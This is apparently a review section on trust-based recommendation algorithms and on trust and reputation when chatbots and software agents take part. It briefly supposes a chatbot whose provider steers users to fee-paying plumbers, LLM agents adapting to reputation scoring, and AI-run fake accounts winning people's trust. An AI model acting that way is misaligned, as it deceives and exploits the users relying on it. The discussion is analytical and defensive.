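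Trust-based methods also made more large mistakes. On controversial reviews, the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 1.20 for FilmTrust's formula with direct trust and 1.13 for collaborative filtering. Victor and colleagues suggest that the predictions may have relied on too few trusted raters, sometimes only one, which is the same weakness as in the *Jaws* example.

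The test wasn't entirely fair to Golbeck's method because Epinions' trust ratings were yes-or-no. Every trusted person had the same weight, so the formula became a plain average of trusted people's ratings. Victor and colleagues knew of no public data with trust ratings on a scale.

Trust has a clearer advantage with new members. Collaborative filtering needs people with several ratings in common, and someone who has rated only two products may have no match. Naming one trusted person can connect them to thousands of ratings. In *Probabilistic Models for Recommendation in Social Networks*, Jamali (2013) compared the two approaches on Epinions, where 49% of users had given fewer than five ratings. For these users, collaborative filtering could make a prediction in only 16% of cases, with a root mean squared error of 1.50, while TidalTrust could make one in 57%, with an error of 1.22. Among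 all users, TidalTrust's coverage was 82% and its error 1.11, compared with 68% and 1.28 for collaborative filtering.

The gap was smaller on Flixster, a film site with more ratings per user, where TidalTrust's error was 0.88 and collaborative filtering's was 0.91. Flixster asked many of its users to rate the same 50 films, much as FilmTrust had done, and Jamali removed those films to reduce bias. Jamali's own method, TrustWalker, did better than TidalTrust on both sites. It follows random chains through the network and can use a trusted person's rating of a similar item when nobody nearby has rated the item itself. On Epinions this raised coverage among all users to 93%.

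Jamali's results are good evidence that trust can make up for a shortage of ratings. But Jamali did not include the simple average, the hardest method to beat on FilmTrust, so the results don't show that personal predictions were worth making for people with many ratings. Massa and Avesani, in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, also found that methods using trust were the most accurate on Epinions and kept good coverage.

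In *Trust-Based Recommendation*, O'Doherty, Jouili and Van Roy used ratings from the film site MovieLens, from Epinions, and from the dating site LibimSeTi, whose members rate one another's profiles. Two of these datasets had no trust ratings, so the researchers calculated "trust" for all three from patterns in who had rated what. For example, two people received a higher value if they had rated the same obscure items. The table shows the average errors when the researchers hid 10% of the ratings.

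| Method | MovieLens (scale 1–5) | Epinions (scale 1–5) | LibimSeTi (scale 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.755 | 0.898 | 1.459 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.707 | 0.966 | 1.444 |
| FilmTrust's formula | 0.756 | 0.919 | 1.430 |
| Collaborative filtering with trust replacing similarity | 0.700 | 0.927 | 1.410 |

FilmTrust's formula beat the simple average only on the dating site, where many ratings were at either end of the scale. On Epinions, the simple average beat every personalized method, probably because 74% of the ratings were 4 or 5. These results agree with Golbeck's finding that trust is most useful when people disagree.

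The last method in the table corrects for people who rate generously or harshly. It starts from Alice's average rating, then adjusts it according to how far the people she trusts rated the item above or below their own averages. FilmTrust's formula doesn't make this correction, so if Bob gives everything an extra star, Alice's recommendations will be too high. On MovieLens, the correction seems to have mattered much more than trust. Adding it to the trust-based formula reduced the error from 0.756 to 0.700, while replacing similarity with trust reduced it only from 0.707 to 0.700.

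O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that trust-based methods generally outperform the corresponding standard ones. However, nobody had said whom they trusted, so the study's "trust" was another measure of similarity. The study is a useful test of the formulas, but it cannot show whether asking people to rate their friends is worthwhile.

There are reasons besides accuracy to base recommendations on trust. Victor and colleagues point out that a dishonest seller can manipulate collaborative filtering by copying Alice's ratings, which makes the seller's account look like her closest match. A trust-based system would ignore that account unless Alice, or somebody she trusts, had chosen to trust it. They also argue that recommendations that come through friends are easier to understand.

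### Use by other researchers

TidalTrust became a standard method for comparison, as in the studies by Victor and colleagues and by Jamali. The Maryland group's approach was similar to that of Moleskiing, a website that recommended ski mountaineering routes using information from trusted people. According to Victor and colleagues, Moleskiing used FOAF files with trust ratings from 1 to 9, the same scale as in the 2003 Maryland vocabulary. The University of Maryland's online archive has recorded more than 47,000 downloads of Golbeck's dissertation, though a download does not mean that anybody used the work.

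Researchers also used FilmTrust's data to test other methods. By 2009 the site had 29,551 ratings from 1,254 people, and DuBois and colleagues used it because they had no access to any other network with both trust ratings and item ratings. R Documentation's *filmtrust explicit dataset* describes a later version with 35,494 ratings of 2,071 films by 1,508 people. This version comes from LibRec's datasets, LibRec being a collection of recommendation software, and researchers can load it into R, a programming language for statistics.

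The dataset is small and unusually dense: about 1.1% of possible person-film pairs have a rating, compared with less than 0.01% of person-product pairs in Jamali's Epinions data. Its size and density make it convenient for quick experiments, but a method that works on FilmTrust could perform poorly on a large site where most people have rated almost nothing. The social network is much sparser than the ratings. The shared data contain only 1,853 trust links among 1,642 people, or just over one each, so many members have few or no alternative chains of trust for an algorithm to choose between.

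## Trust and reputation when AI systems take part

Golbeck and Hendler's trust papers were about people rating people, but an AI system can now take any of the roles in their calculation. It is the sink (the one being judged) when somebody decides whether to believe a chatbot, and an adviser when its assessment of a seller counts towards a decision. It can be the source (the one judging) when an agent, a program that acts on somebody's behalf, chooses which other programs to deal with. The papers did not predict this, and some later researchers met similar problems without citing them.

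### What Hendler and Golbeck said later

Hendler was interested in software agents before the trust research began. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, Hendler and Ora Lassila opened their *Scientific American* article on the Semantic Web with Pete and Lucy, whose agents find a clinic for their mother and arrange who will take her there. In *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination*, Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues report that Hendler said in a January 2025 talk that agents still could not do this. According to the summary of a podcast interview, Knowledge Graph Insights' *Jim Hendler* (2026), this is partly because the big internet companies' systems do not work together well enough.

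Hendler returned to Pete and Lucy in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, a 2026 paper he wrote with Hogan and Lassila. The three researchers call for agents that are reliable, pursue their users' aims and can explain how they reached a result. They also want agents "that trust the agents of users whom their users trust", so Pete's agent should trust Lucy's if Pete trusts Lucy.

This looks like transitivity, but the paper does not cite the Maryland trust research and gives no formula. The rule also doesn't account for the reliability of the agent itself, which depends partly on the company that made it. Pete may trust his sister completely but know that she installs any free app she sees. The rule doesn't cover the clinic's agent either if neither Pete nor Lucy knows the clinic. Pete's agent would need some kind of trust metric to deal with this stranger problem.

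In *Social Machines* (2016), written for general readers, Hendler and Mulvehill ask what patients should know before choosing between a human doctor and a machine. Golbeck raised the concern in a 2023 lecture that AI learns from past decisions and so picks up people's biases, as reported in Maryland Today's *‘Beyond the Field’ Homecoming Address Takes on Promise—and Risks—of AI* (2023). That is a reason for caution about AI advice, but it does not extend her trust calculations to AI systems.

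### Reputation among software agents

At the 2025 seminar, a working group that included Hendler discussed how organisations could share knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that programs can read. In one example, a car maker combines data from the suppliers of seats and screws, and contracts make each supplier responsible for its part. In another, independent researchers exchange knowledge without contracts. The group considered reputation and provenance (a record of where information came from) critical in the second kind of network. However, the group did not specify who would rate whom or how to combine the ratings, so its idea about reputation could not be tested.

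Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles, in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (2019), did specify a method and tested it on simulated agents. Unlike the members of Golbeck's networks, who entered a rating and left it there, these agents observe what happens after they take advice. The method, ITEA, works in rounds:

1. Each adviser gives the source an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that a dealing with each sink will go well.
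2. The source takes a weighted average of the estimates for each sink. All advisers start with the same weight.
3. The source deals with the sink that has the highest average, and records a success (1) or a failure (0).
4. The source lowers each adviser's weight for that sink according to how wrong the estimate was.

The last step uses this formula, in which the loss is the squared difference between estimate and outcome, and η (eta) sets how fast the weights change:

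new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

Suppose two advisers start with equal weight and estimate a seller's chance of success at 0.9 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55. The source goes ahead and the deal succeeds, so the advisers' losses are 0.01 and 0.64. With η set to 1 for simplicity, the first adviser now has 65% of the total weight, and the same two estimates would average 0.66.

TidalTrust weights advisers by how much the source says it trusts them, whereas ITEA weights them by how good their advice has been. ITEA avoids Golbeck's problem of using one number for two kinds of trust, because its weights measure only the quality of advice. It also keeps separate weights for each sink, so an adviser who lies about one competitor can still give useful advice about everybody else.

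The simulation had one source, 10 sinks and 100 advisers. Each adviser had about 300 dealings with each sink beforehand, so an honest adviser knew each sink well. Parhizkar and colleagues made some advisers dishonest in one of six ways, such as reporting at random or disparaging good sinks. They compared ITEA with four more complicated methods, averaging over 100 random sets of sinks. ITEA matched or beat all four in the vast majority of settings and needed much less computing.

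The researchers also found that, for any two methods, they could make either one win by choosing the right set of sinks. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on a single set, such as those in earlier studies. Their own simulation was also simplified, in that each sink's chance of success never changed, every interaction clearly succeeded or failed, and the advisers followed fixed rules. Agents built on language models, unlike these advisers, may adapt to the scoring.

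### How people judge a chatbot

The Maryland algorithms depend on people's ratings being roughly right. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. According to the University of Maryland's account of the team's research, *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, people who find an AI helpful and smooth to use are likely to trust their gut feeling over an outside warning that the AI is biased.

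This finding makes it seem less likely that publishing safety ratings would correct people's trust. It also suggests that users' ratings of a chatbot might partly measure how pleasant it was to use. But the finding is about how people react to a warning, not whether their trust matches the chatbot's reliability. To test that, researchers would have to compare each person's trust with how often the chatbot was wrong on the same tasks.

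Readers may also trust an answer because of where it appears. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many readers treat fluent writing as a sign of truth, especially inside a search engine or email program they already trust. If so, their trust in the program extends to text that nobody has checked. The article is a commentary, so this is more a plausible explanation than a measured effect.

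Feelings about a chatbot can also change with use. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 27 users of Snapchat's My AI over four weeks to study how their trust developed. A stored rating like those on FilmTrust would not reflect any such change unless the user edited it.

### Whose good outcome?

Golbeck assumes that when Alice asks Bob about plumbers, he wants her to find a good one. A chatbot's provider may want something else. Lionel Robert, an expert on human-AI interaction, points out that dependence on chatbots is a problem for users but good for business (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Robert*).

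Golbeck's definition of trust still applies when a chatbot has a conflict of interest, because Alice is the one making the commitment and the outcome should be good for her. But her rating may not reveal the conflict. Suppose a chatbot's provider earns a fee from certain plumbers. The chatbot recommends one of them, he fixes the boiler, and Alice gives the chatbot a 9. She never learns that an equally good plumber would have charged half as much. If her friends then rely on her rating, they will also trust the chatbot too much.

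Hogan and colleagues propose that users control their personal data and set rules for what their agents must and must not do. They add that traditions going back to the Code of Hammurabi have divided responsibility between an agent and whoever empowered it. Rules would help most where a breach is easy to detect, as with "do not send my medical records to an insurer". "Find me the best plumber" is much harder to enforce, because Alice would have to know about the plumbers her agent left out. The paper is a call to action and does not test these ideas.

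### When the model changes

Anyone who relies on an old trust rating of a person assumes that the person hasn't changed much. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the chatbot's name, so old ratings may describe a system that no longer exists.

The simulated advisers in Parhizkar and colleagues' study calculated their own trust in a sink as (p + 1) ÷ (p + n + 2), where p is the number of successful dealings and n the number of failures. If 270 of 300 dealings with an AI system have gone well, its rating is 0.90. If an update then made it fail half the time, its rating would still be 0.70 after another 300 dealings. A long record makes the rating more reliable, but it also makes the formula slower to respond to such a change.

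*SocialTrust* (Caverlee, Liu and Webb, 2008) proposes a rating for members of online communities that adds together the member's current trustworthiness, the average of their past ratings, and how fast their current trustworthiness is changing. The third quantity is meant to catch people who build up a good name and then abuse it. Giving more weight to current behaviour makes the rating respond faster, but also makes a brief lapse count for more. Caverlee and colleagues tested only the first quantity, so how well the combination works is unknown.

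Another option is to attach each rating to a particular version. The 2025 seminar group suggested keeping versioned snapshots of outside data sources, so that people could reproduce a result after a source had changed or disappeared. Applied to models, the same approach would keep an old model's rating from carrying over to a new one. But every update would then start with no record, and a provider could escape a bad reputation by releasing another version. ITEA has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it gives each new adviser the average weight of all the advisers. An adviser with a below-average weight would gain by leaving and returning under a new name.

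### Many copies, one opinion

Majority voting improves accuracy only if advisers make different mistakes. If a hundred advisers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If all hundred are copies of one model and give the same answer, the majority is still right 70% of the time.

Copies of a model can disagree because they may have different instructions and their answers vary somewhat at random, which can make them look more independent than they are. Suppose three copies are each right 70% of the time, share an answer on half of all questions, and make independent mistakes on the rest. Their majority would be right about 74% of the time, only four percentage points more than a single copy. Models from different companies can also share mistakes if they learned from the same material. Jøsang and colleagues give a similar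 example of friends who had all seen the same weather forecast.

ITEA offers some protection. With a suitable η, the source's total loss provably exceeds the best adviser's by no more than √(T × ln K ÷ 2), where K is the number of advisers and T the number of dealings. For 100 advisers and 1,000 dealings with one sink, this limit is about 48, or less than 0.05 per dealing on a scale where the worst loss is 1. The proof does not require the advisers to be independent, so even 90 bad copies cannot outweigh one good adviser indefinitely.

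This guarantee doesn't protect against a blind spot that every adviser shares, because the best adviser has it too. The source also corrects its weights only for sinks it deals with. It soon finds out when copies overrate a bad seller, but if they underrate a good one, it may never deal with that seller and so never discover the error.

With provenance records showing the model and documents behind each opinion, a program could count ten copies as one adviser. This depends on providers giving honest records, and the records would not reveal every overlap in what two models had learned. The agent would also have to use the records sensibly. The Max Planck Society interview *The foundations of AI systems are flaky* describes a chatbot whose web search returns conflicting health advice from a leading medical journal and a social media influencer. The interviewee considers it very unclear whether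 the chatbot would trust the journal more.

### When fake accounts are cheap

A trust metric is attack-resistant if someone who controls many accounts can do little to change its results. A simple average is not attack-resistant. If three honest members each rate a seller 2 out of 10 and an attacker adds 97 accounts that each give a 10, the average rises from 2 to 9.8.

TidalTrust would ignore those 97 ratings unless a chain of trust led from Alice to one of the accounts. The attacker therefore has to win an honest person's trust, which used to take more effort than opening an account. One careless friend may be enough, because if Alice's friend trusts a fake account and no other account that close to her has rated the seller, the fake account's rating becomes her estimate. AI makes winning trust easier too, because a program can hold friendly conversations with thousands of people at once.

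Caverlee and colleagues designed SocialTrust with malicious members in mind. They cite other early research on trust in the Semantic Web, but not Golbeck or Hendler. SocialTrust is a global metric, like PageRank, but it also considers the "link quality" of each member, which depends on the member's contacts. In its simplest form, link quality is the member's own feedback score multiplied by the average score of their contacts, with all scores between 0 and 1. A member who scores 0.9 has a link quality of 0.81 if their contacts also average 0.9, but only 0.36 if their contacts average 0.4. A low link quality reduces the value of that member's recommendations.

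The researchers tested SocialTrust on a network of about 5.2 million MySpace profiles and 19 million links, which they had collected in 2006. In the simulation, members looked for people who might answer a question and asked those with the highest trust ratings. Malicious members always gave useless answers, and honest ones did so 5% of the time. As the researchers raised the share of malicious members from 10% to 70%, the answers members got using SocialTrust remained good, while PageRank and a method equivalent to EigenTrust did nearly as badly as choosing at random. Link quality made the biggest difference. SocialTrust also remained effective when the malicious members were clustered together as friends.

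How well the ratings withstood malicious members depended on the voting rules. When members had unlimited votes, even a small share of malicious members ruined the ratings. Giving everyone an equal, limited number of votes worked until about half the network was malicious, then failed quickly. Giving trusted members more votes worked fairly well even when 70% of the network was malicious.

That last result depends on how the attack began. The malicious members arrived in steps of 10% of the network, so honest members had time to vote each group down before the next appeared. Caverlee and colleagues acknowledge that if 70% had turned malicious at once, the quality of answers would have fallen steeply. Every member starts with the same trust score, which favours whoever can open the most accounts on the first day. The simulated attackers were existing MySpace profiles with real friends. New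 fake accounts would have fewer links to honest people, which should make each one weaker, but there could be far more of them.

Charging for accounts or checking identities would make such an attack harder. Hogan and colleagues list verifiable credentials, digital statements whose origin a program can check, among the tools already available for building agents. A credential could tie an agent to a real person or company, so that a thousand agents with one owner would count as one. Requiring credentials would also make registration harder for honest people who want to stay anonymous. As with digital signatures, Alice could know who owns an agent without knowing whether its advice is good.
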